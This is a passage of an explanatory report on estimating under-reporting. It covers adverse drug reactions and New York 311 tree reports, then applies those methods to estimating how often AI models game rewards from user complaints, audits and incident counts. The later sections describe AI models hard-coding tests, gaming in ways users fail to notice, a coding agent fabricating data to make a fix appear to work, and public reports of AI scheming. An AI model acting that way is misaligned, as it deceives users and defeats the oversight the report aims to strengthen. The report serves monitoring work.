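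To measure under-reporting, researchers usually check how many of the reactions found in a group of closely monitored patients reached the reporting system. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries, which produced 43 estimates. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%.

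Small differences between those percentages imply very different corrections. At 82%, each report stands for about 6 reactions, at 94% for about 17, and at 98% for 50. A regulator who multiplied every count by 17 could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and half of the estimates lie outside the range of 6 to 50. The close monitoring probably misses some reactions too, which would make the true under-reporting worse.

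Studies in general practice partly support the expectation that people report serious reactions much more often than others. Five of the ten studies indicated median under-reporting of 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious or severe ones. At those rates, serious reactions would make up about four times as large a share of the reports as of the reactions themselves. But in five of the eight hospital studies, median under-reporting of more serious reactions was still 95%. Across 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, it was 85%.

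More recent estimates of how often severe reactions are reported vary just as much. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a later review, cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which large areas of skin peel away. Only 4% were reported to the national monitoring program over six years. The review also cites an Australian hospital study in which 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file, and a group of 80 patients with anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, of whom 47.5% did. No doctor could overlook toxic epidermal necrolysis, so the missing Canadian cases must have been noticed but not reported. The Australian figures come from small groups, and a hospital that studies its own reporting may well be better at it than most.

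The reporting rate also depends on who could file the report. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had found under-reporting was strongly related to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) is a separate review of under-reporting by patients. If a regulator starts to accept more reports from patients, a correction calculated from doctors' reports may no longer apply.

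A regulator or company can also estimate the reporting rate for a single drug. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, who worked for the eye-drug maker Laboratorios Sophia, estimated it for a glaucoma treatment and for artificial tears (*Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, 2022). They compared voluntary reports per 10,000 standard daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 doses in a study that actively looked for reactions. If the first figure were 0.2 and the second 10, the reporting rate would be 2%. The estimate is reliable only if the active study covers similar patients and counts the same kinds of reaction.

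The FDA's Sentinel System is a much larger source of this kind. It draws on insurance claims and health records for more than 300 million people, according to the FDA's *Understanding CDER's Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data*. These records show both who took a drug and who fell ill, whether or not anyone suspected a connection. They don't include problems for which the patient never saw a doctor.

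### The two-year peak

Analysts have long believed that reports about a new drug rise for two years and then decline, a pattern known as the Weber effect. If it held generally, a two-year-old drug would look less safe than an equally safe six-year-old one, and a falling count would not mean that a drug had become safer. Chhabra, Chen and Weiss, in *Adverse event reporting patterns of newly approved drugs in the USA*, re-examined the pattern for drugs approved in 2006, because reporting policies and communication about drug safety had changed since researchers first described the effect.

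The largest of these tests, *The Weber Effect and the United States Food and Drug Administration* (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014), analyzed 62 drugs approved from 2006 to 2010 and found no such general pattern. Reports increased from quarter to quarter at first, then held fairly steady instead of dropping away after two years, according to Fierce Pharma's *Contrary to popular belief, side-effect reports on new meds*.

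Some drugs still show the peak. *Diverging Safety Signals* followed reports in the European Union on three treatments for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Reports on nusinersen peaked at the end of its second year and then fell by about 16% a year, but reports on the other two did not follow this pattern. The study counted reports without dividing them by the number of patients, so the decline may partly reflect patients who switched to another treatment. An analyst therefore can't correct for a drug's age with one standard curve and has to examine how each drug's use changed.

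### Surges after warnings and rule changes

Publicity can also raise the number of reports. After the FDA issued an alert about cerivastatin, a statin used to lower cholesterol, FDA researchers found a large increase in reports of severe muscle breakdown for statins. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* calls a rise in reports for the drug in the news a notoriety effect, and a rise for related drugs a ripple effect. Other studies have found surges in reports after three of four regulatory warnings in Italy and after media coverage of antihistamines in the Netherlands.

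These studies each covered one drug or a few, which researchers may have chosen because something striking had happened. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) studied 100 drugs with FDA alerts. For the 43 drugs with a long enough history, they also set a sham alert date five quarters before the real one. Reports rose by at least 50% within two quarters for 7 of the 43 drugs after the real alert, and for 7 after the sham date. Over four quarters, the count was 12 for both.

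Hoffman and colleagues also looked only at reports of the side effect named in the alert, for 61 pairs of drug and side effect. Over four quarters, these reports rose by at least 50% in 17 pairs after the real alert and in 33 after the sham date. They concluded that alerts did not significantly affect most reporting, although reports for a few drugs clearly surged.

The comparison is less reassuring than it appears, because the year after each sham date was the year before the real alert. The FDA often issues an alert because reports are accumulating, and that buildup would count as an increase after the sham date. An alert may also reduce prescribing, which could hide a rise in the reporting rate. If it halves the number of patients and doubles the chance that a case gets reported, the number of reports stays the same. Four of the five researchers worked for AdverseEvents, Inc., whose business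 depended on the FDA's data, so they had some interest in finding the data sound. The study does show that not every warning leads to a surge in reports.

Changes in reporting rules can also change the number of reports. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions*, a study of German reports on ADHD medicines for children and adolescents, found that reports rose between 2017 and 2018. It attributes the rise to European rules that also required companies to forward reports of non-serious reactions. Most of the increase came from consumers and concerned non-serious reactions. Reports fell between 2021 and 2022, perhaps because people were busy reporting reactions to COVID-19 vaccines.

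### The proportional reporting ratio

Regulators can look for a problem without knowing how many people took a drug by comparing its reports with reports about other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio, which the UK's medicines regulator uses according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*, starts from a table with two rows and two columns. Here it is with invented numbers for a drug X and reports of an abnormally slow heartbeat:

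| | Slow heartbeat | All other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | A = 40 | B = 960 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | C = 2,000 | D = 198,000 | 200,000 |

The ratio divides the share of drug X's reports that mention a slow heartbeat by the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = [A / (A + B)] ÷ [C / (C + D)] = (40 / 1,000) ÷ (2,000 / 200,000) = 4% ÷ 1% = 4

The share of reports that mention a slow heartbeat is four times as high for drug X as for other drugs. *Therapeutic class-specific signal detection of bradycardia associated with propranolol hydrochloride* applies the same table to the heart drug propranolol.

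Analysts then need a rule for when a ratio deserves attention. *Risk of drug-induced angioedema* uses a common one: at least 3 reports, a ratio of 2 or more and a chi-square value of 4 or more. Chi-square measures how far the counts are from those expected if the drug and the event were unrelated, and a value of 4 or more would arise by chance slightly less than one time in twenty. For drug X it is about 89. The propranolol study uses a minimum ratio of 3 instead of 2, so the cut-offs are partly a matter of convention.

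A drug that passes has produced a signal, which the FDA defines as information suggesting a possible new causal link that is likely enough to justify checking. The reviewers then read the individual reports and, where feasible, study patients whose drug use and diagnoses are on record, which is the only way to show how common the problem is.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 reports about drug X, or 4%, mention a particular reaction, compared with 1% of reports about other drugs. The ratio of the two percentages is 4, but it can't show how common the reaction is among patients, because it doesn't include the number of patients or the number of reactions. The 40 reports could come from 10,000 patients or 10 million, and the ratio would still be 4. It would also be 4 if people reported only half as many of drug X's events of every kind, since 20 out of 500 is still 4%. The ratio is therefore useful when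 nobody knows the reporting rate.

The ratio can also miss harm altogether. If a drug causes ten times as many side effects of every kind as other drugs do, each kind still makes up the usual share of the drug's reports. The ratio is then 1 for every kind, and the drug produces no signal.

The ratio also does not cancel changes that affect only one drug and one event. If a news story doubles the reports of slow heartbeat for drug X, the share becomes 80 out of 1,040 and the ratio rises to 7.7, even though the drug has not changed. Heavy reporting of the same event for another drug can instead hide a signal, which specialists call masking. If another drug brought in 4,000 extra reports of slow heartbeat, the comparison share would rise from 1% to 2.9% and drug X's ratio would fall to about 1.4, below the threshold.

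### Repeat reports about New York's trees

New Yorkers report damaged trees, potholes and similar problems through the city's 311 system, which receives more than 3 million reports a year. If one neighborhood sends few reports about trees, its trees may be healthy or its residents may rarely report. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) separates these explanations by counting how often different people reported the same incident.

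Once a first report establishes that an incident exists, later reports about it help show how readily people in that area report. The fewer repeat reports damaged trees in an area usually attract, the larger the share of incidents there that probably goes unreported. The idea comes from ecology, where the number of repeat sightings helps researchers estimate how many species they have yet to see. Liu and colleagues prove that, in their model, nobody can separate the rate of incidents from the rate of reporting without the repeat reports.

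The method works as follows. Each incident begins at a time nobody records, and reports about it then arrive at random at a constant average rate, λ, until the city deals with it. The researchers start counting just after the first report and stop when the city inspects or repairs the tree, or after 100 days in their main analysis. In its simplest form, the estimate is

λ = total repeat reports ÷ total days of observation

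Suppose the city has three damaged trees on record. It inspects them 10, 20 and 30 days after their first reports, and by then they have received 1, 2 and 0 repeat reports. The estimate of λ is 3 / 60 = 0.05 reports a day, so the average time between an incident and its first report is 1 / 0.05 = 20 days.

The model can also be used to estimate how many incidents go unreported. If damage of this kind lasts 30 days before it disappears for other reasons, the chance that nobody reports it is e^(−0.05 × 30), or 22%. For every 78 incidents on record, about 100 would have occurred. This estimate depends on how long unreported damage lasts, which can't be determined from the repeat reports.

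The estimate depends on when counting starts and stops. Counting the first report would inflate the estimated rate, because the city knows only about incidents with at least one. Stopping just before the second report would always give zero repeats, whatever the true rate. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate remains valid if the stopping time depends on the reporting rate only through the reports already received. The city can therefore inspect a tree sooner because several people have complained about it, and the estimate will still be valid.

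The New York data covered 223,416 requests about street trees from June 2017 to June 2020. The parks department supplied anonymized identities of the reporters, which let the researchers remove repeat reports from the same person. They also adjusted for the kind of incident, the condition of the tree and the risk an inspector had assigned to it. Their estimates of the average delay before the first report were:

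| Incident | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition, high risk score | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or sidewalk problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

People reported comparable incidents about twice as quickly in Manhattan as in Queens. The gap was larger between smaller areas, and incidents in downtown Manhattan were reported at about three times the rate of those in parts of Queens. Reporting was faster in areas with more residents per square mile, higher incomes, more college graduates and a larger white population. Each association was modest. For example, a one-standard-deviation increase in the white share of the population went with a 5.8% higher reporting rate. The study does not claim that any of these factors caused the gap.

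Counting reports would have led to a different conclusion, because areas with more reported incidents per tree had, if anything, slightly lower reporting rates. Slow reporting also added to the delay from slow repairs. Including the estimated wait for the first report, the city resolved the most dangerous incidents within about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 days in Queens.

Several checks support the method. As expected, hazards had a higher reporting rate than less urgent problems, and root problems, which are often underground, had the lowest. The researchers also checked their estimates against storms, when the time of the damage is approximately known. More than 900,000 reports from Chicago gave broadly similar results, though some links with income and race differed.

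A constant rate does not fit the data perfectly. Many more incidents had no repeat report than the simple model predicts, so the researchers added a term for the extra zeros, which they estimated at 66% of incidents. The delays in the table come from the reporting rate without that term, so the comparison between boroughs is probably more reliable than the number of days. If some incidents within a category are also much harder to notice than others, most repeat reports will come from the obvious ones, and the method will overestimate how often people report the rest.

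People must also report independently. Reports of a fallen branch on a public street are fairly independent, because strangers pass it separately. Liu and colleagues warn that the method does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in an apartment, because the few people who know about them are likely to talk to each other. They suggest that the method could apply to software bugs on public trackers such as GitHub, where different users run into the same fault.

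### What each method needs

The drug methods can only count adverse events until someone establishes which ones the drug caused. City inspectors have an easier task, since they can visit the tree. The methods also need the following:

| Method | What it estimates | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reports divided by use | Reports per prescription or dose | A sound count of use and, for comparisons, the same reporting rate in both groups or periods |
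| Comparison with active surveillance | The share of cases that people report | A similar group in which someone looked for every case, using the same definition of a case |
| Proportional reporting ratio | Whether an event is unusually prominent among a product's reports | Consistent categories, many reports on other products, and no publicity or rule change that affects only one pair of product and event |
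| Repeat reports | The reporting rate and the delay before the first report | Incidents that several people can encounter independently, records that link reports of the same incident, a known time at which to stop counting, and a fairly steady reporting rate |

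## Calculating prevalence from complaint counts

Drug regulators and city governments have ways to correct for unreported problems, and a developer estimating gaming from complaints needs a similar correction. In the equation c = p·n·r + b, the developer knows the complaint rate c and wants to find the prevalence p, but usually doesn't know the noticing rate n, the reporting rate r or the background rate b. The inputs in the examples below are invented unless a source is given.

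### A million interactions

Suppose a model has a million interactions with users in a month and games 2% of them. Users notice 20% of the gamed outputs, and 1% of those who notice complain. Another 0.1% of all interactions lead to a complaint for some other reason. The model has produced 20,000 gamed outputs. Users notice 4,000 of them and complain about 40 of those. The developer receives these 40 complaints mixed with 1,000 others.

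| Scenario | Gamed outputs | Noticed | Gaming complaints | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20,000 | 4,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 1,040 |
| Gaming doubles | 40,000 | 8,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| Background rises by 10% | 20,000 | 4,000 | 40 | 1,100 | 1,140 |
| Gaming doubles and noticing halves | 40,000 | 4,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 1,040 |

If reward gaming produces 40 complaints and other problems produce 1,000, doubling the gaming adds 40 complaints, while a 10% rise in the other complaints, which a short outage could cause, adds 100. If gaming doubles but users notice it half as often, as may happen when training rewards approval, the total does not change.

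Chance could also hide the rise of 40, because a monthly count of about 1,000 typically varies by about 32, its square root, even when nothing has changed. Chance matters less for a product with 100 million interactions, where doubling the gaming would add 4,000 complaints and the typical variation is about 320. But a 10% rise in background complaints would add 10,000, so a change in the background could still hide the increase from gaming.

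### Bounds on prevalence

The developer can remove the background by reading the complaints and counting only those about gaming. If it sorts them perfectly, it has 40 gaming complaints per million interactions, and the equation becomes

p = gaming complaint rate ÷ capture rate

where the capture rate is n·r. If the capture rate lies between 0.05% and 1%, the prevalence lies between 0.004% ÷ 0.05% = 8% and 0.004% ÷ 1% = 0.4%.

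The complaints can't narrow this twentyfold range. They show only that the model gamed at least 40 outputs in a million, and with a capture rate of 0.005%, the prevalence would be 80%. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a similar calculation for AI incident databases, using bounds from Charles Manski's work. The range of true values that fit the data widens as the share of unreported incidents grows.

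Filling in the unknown rates from published studies gives a much narrower range for prevalence, but the range is not trustworthy. The Cider Chat logs suggest a reporting rate of about 1.1%. Evaluators rejected 30% to 52% of the wrong answers that Wen and colleagues' models produced after training on approval. Multiplying these rates gives a capture rate of 0.33% to 0.57%, and so a prevalence of 0.7% to 1.2%. The reporting rate comes from Google programmers rating answers of all kinds, and the rejection rates come from paid evaluators who knew that some answers were wrong.

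A survey of users would not supply the noticing rate either. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants reported experiencing hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), 18% had not, and 14% were unsure. If each participant had received 100 hallucinated answers, a noticing rate of 1.1% per answer would be enough for 68% of them to notice at least one. If each had received 10, the rate would have to be about 11%. Nobody knows how many hallucinations the participants received, because they can't report the ones they missed.

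Sorting errors add to the uncertainty. Suppose the staff recognize 75% of the gaming complaints but mislabel 2% of the other 1,000 as gaming. They would count 30 + 20 = 50 gaming complaints instead of 40. If gaming complaints then doubled, their count would rise from 50 to 80, an increase of 60% instead of 100%.

### Calibration by audit

An audit can supply the missing capture rate. Suppose reviewers check 500 interactions drawn at random from the same month and find that the model gamed 10 of them. The estimated prevalence is 2%, and the capture rate is 0.004% ÷ 2% = 0.2%, or one complaint for every 500 gamed outputs.

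The developer has to divide the complaint rate by the audit's gaming rate because the audit is too small to measure the capture rate directly. Its 10 gamed interactions would be expected to lead to only 0.02 complaints. The two rates must therefore describe the same users, products and period. If an audit leaves out some users, as OpenAI's did with business accounts, but the count includes their complaints, the capture rate comes out too high.

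Finding 10 cases in 500 gives a 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's formula) of 1.1% to 3.6% for the prevalence, which puts the capture rate between 0.11% and 0.37%. The count of 40 complaints is also subject to chance, and allowing for both widens the range for the capture rate to roughly 0.1% to 0.4%. An audit of 5,000 interactions that found 100 gamed ones would narrow the interval for the prevalence to between 1.6% and 2.4%.

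Suppose the developer counts 80 gaming complaints per million the next month and the capture rate has not changed. The estimated prevalence is then 4%, with a range of 2.2% to 7.3% from the uncertainty in the audit alone. The developer knows the trend more precisely than the level, because dividing one month's count by the other's cancels the capture rate. Gaming has roughly doubled, with a range of 1.4 to 2.9 times the previous month's level from chance variation in the two complaint counts.

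An audit of 500 would probably miss behavior as rare as GPT-5.4's calculator hacking. But if it found no gaming, the prevalence would probably be below about 0.6%, which is a useful upper bound if the complaints suggest a higher rate.

A developer could use a language model to check far more interactions, but false alarms become a serious problem when gaming is rare. Yang and colleagues' FaithDetector caught 87% of unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2.2% of faithful ones. If a detector with the same error rates checked 10,000 outputs of which 200 were gamed, it would flag 174 of those and about 220 honest ones. The audit would report a prevalence of 3.9%, almost double the true 2%. The developer can correct for this:

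p = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

With these numbers, the result is (3.9 − 2.2) ÷ (87 − 2.2), or 2%. But if the false alarm rate were really 3%, the same 3.9% would mean a prevalence of only about 1.1%. So the developer needs people to check many of the outputs the detector passed, as well as those it flagged.

### When the capture rate stops being valid

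A developer can reasonably reuse a capture rate for a few weeks if the model, the users and the complaint form all stay the same. It should measure the rate again after any of these changes:

- **A new model.** It may game in different ways, which users may find easier or harder to notice.
- **New users.** If more of them are experts, who may report more often, complaints could rise with no change in the model.
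- **Publicity.** Suppose that a news story doubles the reporting rate. The 40 complaints become 80, and the old capture rate gives a prevalence of 4% when it is still 2%.
- **Better-hidden gaming.** Suppose that an update doubles gaming to 4% and cuts the noticing rate from 20% to 5%. Complaints fall from 40 to 20, and the old capture rate gives a prevalence of 1%.

The last of these is the most dangerous because the estimate halves even though gaming has doubled, and the developer would probably see this as a success.

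Users' working habits can also change while the product stays the same. Baumann and colleagues found that the share of recorded coding sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Users in those sessions kept 65.0% of the agent's code, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the agents may have written better code in those sessions, or the users may have checked it less. If users checked less, a capture rate from February would be too high by the summer.

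### Complaints that arrive late

The equation treats complaints as if they arrived at once, but a user may discover a hard-coded function weeks after receiving it. Suppose that a model has a million interactions a week and that 50% of gaming complaints arrive in the same week as the output, 30% a week later and 20% two weeks later. If G is the number of gamed outputs in a given week, the gaming complaints that arrive this week are

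n·r × (0.5 × G this week + 0.3 × G last week + 0.2 × G two weeks ago)

With a capture rate of 0.2% and a prevalence of 2%, the developer receives 40 gaming complaints a week. If an update doubles the prevalence to 4%, the count rises to 60 in the first week, 72 in the second and 80 in the third. A developer that estimated prevalence from the first week's count would get 3%. If it then withdrew the update, complaints would stay above 40 for two more weeks, and someone might wrongly conclude that the rollback had not worked.

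Complaints can arrive late, so the developer should record when each output was produced and count complaints by that date. It can then estimate the final total before all the complaints arrive. If it has received 40 complaints about this week's outputs and normally receives half of them in the first week, it should expect 80 in total. This works only if the delays stay the same, and a news story that sends people back to check old answers would change them. The developer should also wait for late complaints before calibrating against an audit, or it will underestimate the capture rate.

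In 19 of the 36 public AI incidents that *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined, no monitoring alert fired, and people found the fault through an audit, a manual review or a user complaint. The median time to detection was 2 hours for infrastructure failures and 30 days for failures in how a team evaluated its system. Each median is based on a handful of incidents, and the true delays are probably longer because the medians leave out failures that nobody has found.

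### Two channels and their overlap

Without an audit, a developer can try to estimate the number of unreported cases by comparing two complaint channels, a method that ecologists and epidemiologists call capture-recapture. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) cites studies that used it to estimate tuberculosis cases in Portugal and the cases that a cancer registry had missed.

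Suppose that support messages reveal 60 gamed outputs, bug reports reveal 40, and 12 appear in both. Of the 40 in the bug reports, 12 (30%) also reached support. If support messages capture 30% of all gamed outputs, the total must be 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200. In general,

N = n1·n2 ÷ m

where n1 and n2 are the numbers found through each channel, m is the number found through both, and N is the estimated total. (The symbols n1 and n2 have nothing to do with the noticing rate.) The developer has seen 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different gamed outputs, so it would conclude that 112 went unreported.

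The formula assumes that every gamed output has the same chance of reaching a given channel and that reaching one channel does not affect the chance of reaching the other. The first assumption is far from true for gaming. Suppose there were actually 1,000 gamed outputs, of which 200 were easy to notice and 800 were hidden. Each visible one had a 30% chance of reaching support and a 20% chance of reaching the bug tracker, and the hidden ones reached neither. Support would again receive 60 cases and the bug tracker 40, with 12 in both, and the estimate would again be 200. That is the correct number of visible cases but only a fifth of the total. If each hidden output had a 1% chance of reaching each channel, the estimate would rise only to about 270.

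The second assumption is doubtful too. A determined user may both write to support and file a bug, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Other users may choose one channel instead of the other, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too high.

In the Cider Chat data, Nam and colleagues had about 200 rated turns and about 2,900 with a positive or negative tone, and 32 turns had both. The formula gives 200 × 2,900 ÷ 32, or about 18,000 turns to which developers had some reaction, half of all the turns in the study. The researchers' check of the neutral turns suggests a lower figure of about a quarter. With an overlap of only 32, chance alone could move the estimate by a third in either direction, and mistaken tone labels push it upward. Even a perfect estimate would give the number of turns that drew a reaction, which is different from the number of gamed answers.

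Sorting the cases into groups first can help. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates unreported incidents separately for groups such as time periods or regions, with the same reporting systems operating throughout. A developer could likewise make separate estimates for hard-coded tests, false reports and flattery, so that it doesn't treat the visible kinds as representative of the hidden ones. A kind that users never notice would have no cases in either channel, though, so the formula would give 0 × 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined.

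### Repeat reports and proportional ratios

The repeat-report method, which Liu and colleagues used for New York's trees, rarely suits AI outputs because usually only one person sees a chat answer. For a fault that many users encounter, such as a bug in a coding tool, the method would estimate how quickly people report the fault, but not how many outputs it affected.

Public posts about AI failures include repeat reports of the same incident, but these are not independent. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected posts on X in which AI systems appeared to deceive or disobey users, and merged 895 reports into 698 incidents, or 1.28 reports each. If the reports were independent and all incidents were equally likely to attract them, this figure would imply an average of about 0.52 reports per incident, including the incidents with none. About 60% of incidents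 would then have gone unreported, for a total of about 1,700. That total is almost certainly far too low. When an agent deletes someone's email, only the owner sees it happen, and the others who post about it have read the first post. Fourteen of the incidents went viral, which probably added repeats of this kind.

The proportional reporting ratio is easier to apply, since it needs only complaints sorted into consistent categories. In the starting example, 40 of the 1,040 complaints (3.8%) are about gaming. If the share for other models is 1%, the ratio is 3.8. If gaming doubles, the share becomes 80 out of 1,080 and the ratio rises to 7.4, while total complaints rise by less than 4%. If background complaints instead rise by 10%, the ratio falls only to 3.5. The ratio is therefore much better than the total for detecting a rise in gaming.

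Outsiders can also calculate the ratio without knowing how many people use each model. But if gaming doubles and the share of it that users notice halves, the ratio stays at 3.8. Publicity about one model's flattery could distort the ratio too, as publicity can for drugs.

A developer that checks many combinations will also get false alarms. With 25 model versions and 20 kinds of complaint, there are 500 ratios. If each ratio crosses the threshold by chance almost one time in twenty, the developer would get more than 20 signals in a month when nothing was wrong. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) warns of an inflated rate of false discoveries with such ratios. Each signal should lead to an audit of the model and behavior concerned.

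### Published counts of AI failures

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, tried to track AI failures from public reports. They searched for posts that mentioned an AI, expressed suspicion or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. One language model picked out 183,420 possibly relevant posts from almost 3.4 million made between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored these from 0 to 9, and the researchers kept those that scored at least 5.

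The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI by 1.3. Shaffer Shane and colleagues use the latter two increases as baselines for the growth in public attention. They were looking for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that users or developers did not intend, so their count does not measure reward gaming. Scheming and reward gaming sometimes overlap, as when a coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a dashboard and then made up data so that the fix seemed to work.

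The comparison with the baselines is sensible, but it leaves room for other explanations. Incidents grew by a factor of 4.9 and suspicious posts by 1.7, so incidents per suspicious post grew by a factor of about 2.9. If people had also doubled their use of agents, the increase per use would be a factor of about 1.4, which a greater readiness to post screenshots could explain. The researchers acknowledge that wider use of agents or more attention to good evidence may have contributed.

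Labeling errors could also affect the count. The scoring model agreed with two human experts about as well as they agreed with each other, but this was tested on only 52 posts, too few to rule out an error rate as small as 0.2%. If the model wrongly accepted 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, about 370 of the 895 it kept, or 41%, would be false cases.

Incident databases are even weaker evidence of prevalence. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six stages between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone must detect the harm, recognize AI as the cause, record it, and report it, and the database must then pick up the report and judge it in scope. If half of all harms passed each stage, only 1.6% would reach the database. If 60% passed each stage, 4.7% would, so the count would triple with no change in the number of harms. According to the framework, dramatic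 harms to vocal, well-resourced people are the most likely to get through. Reward gaming that nobody notices would fail at the first stage.

Several databases carry warnings against reading their counts as rates. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) states that none of its counts estimates incidence or prevalence, partly because one research site supplies the largest block of its entries and companies that disclose more look worse. The OECD's incident monitor draws on news reports, which probably cover only a subset of incidents, according to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*.

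Studies of recorded sessions come closer to measuring a failure rate because the number of user messages is known. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 failures per user message in code editors and 0.051 in command-line tools, counting only failures that the developer objected to. The rate was 2.6 times as high in editors, but the agents there may not have failed more often. The true rates would be equal if editor users were 2.6 times as likely to object to a failure. Tang and colleagues also point out that developers usually object when an agent breaks an explicit instruction but often fix small coding errors themselves without mentioning them, so the count misses some kinds of failure more than others.

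Baumann and colleagues estimated how much missing sessions could lower their average success score. A language model rated the sessions in their collection at 73.2 out of 100 on average, but users who gave up may never have saved a session. If abandoned sessions made up 10% of the true total and each scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9. At 20% it would be 58.6, and at 30%, 51.2. Scoring every abandoned session zero is harsh, since some people stop once they have what they need.
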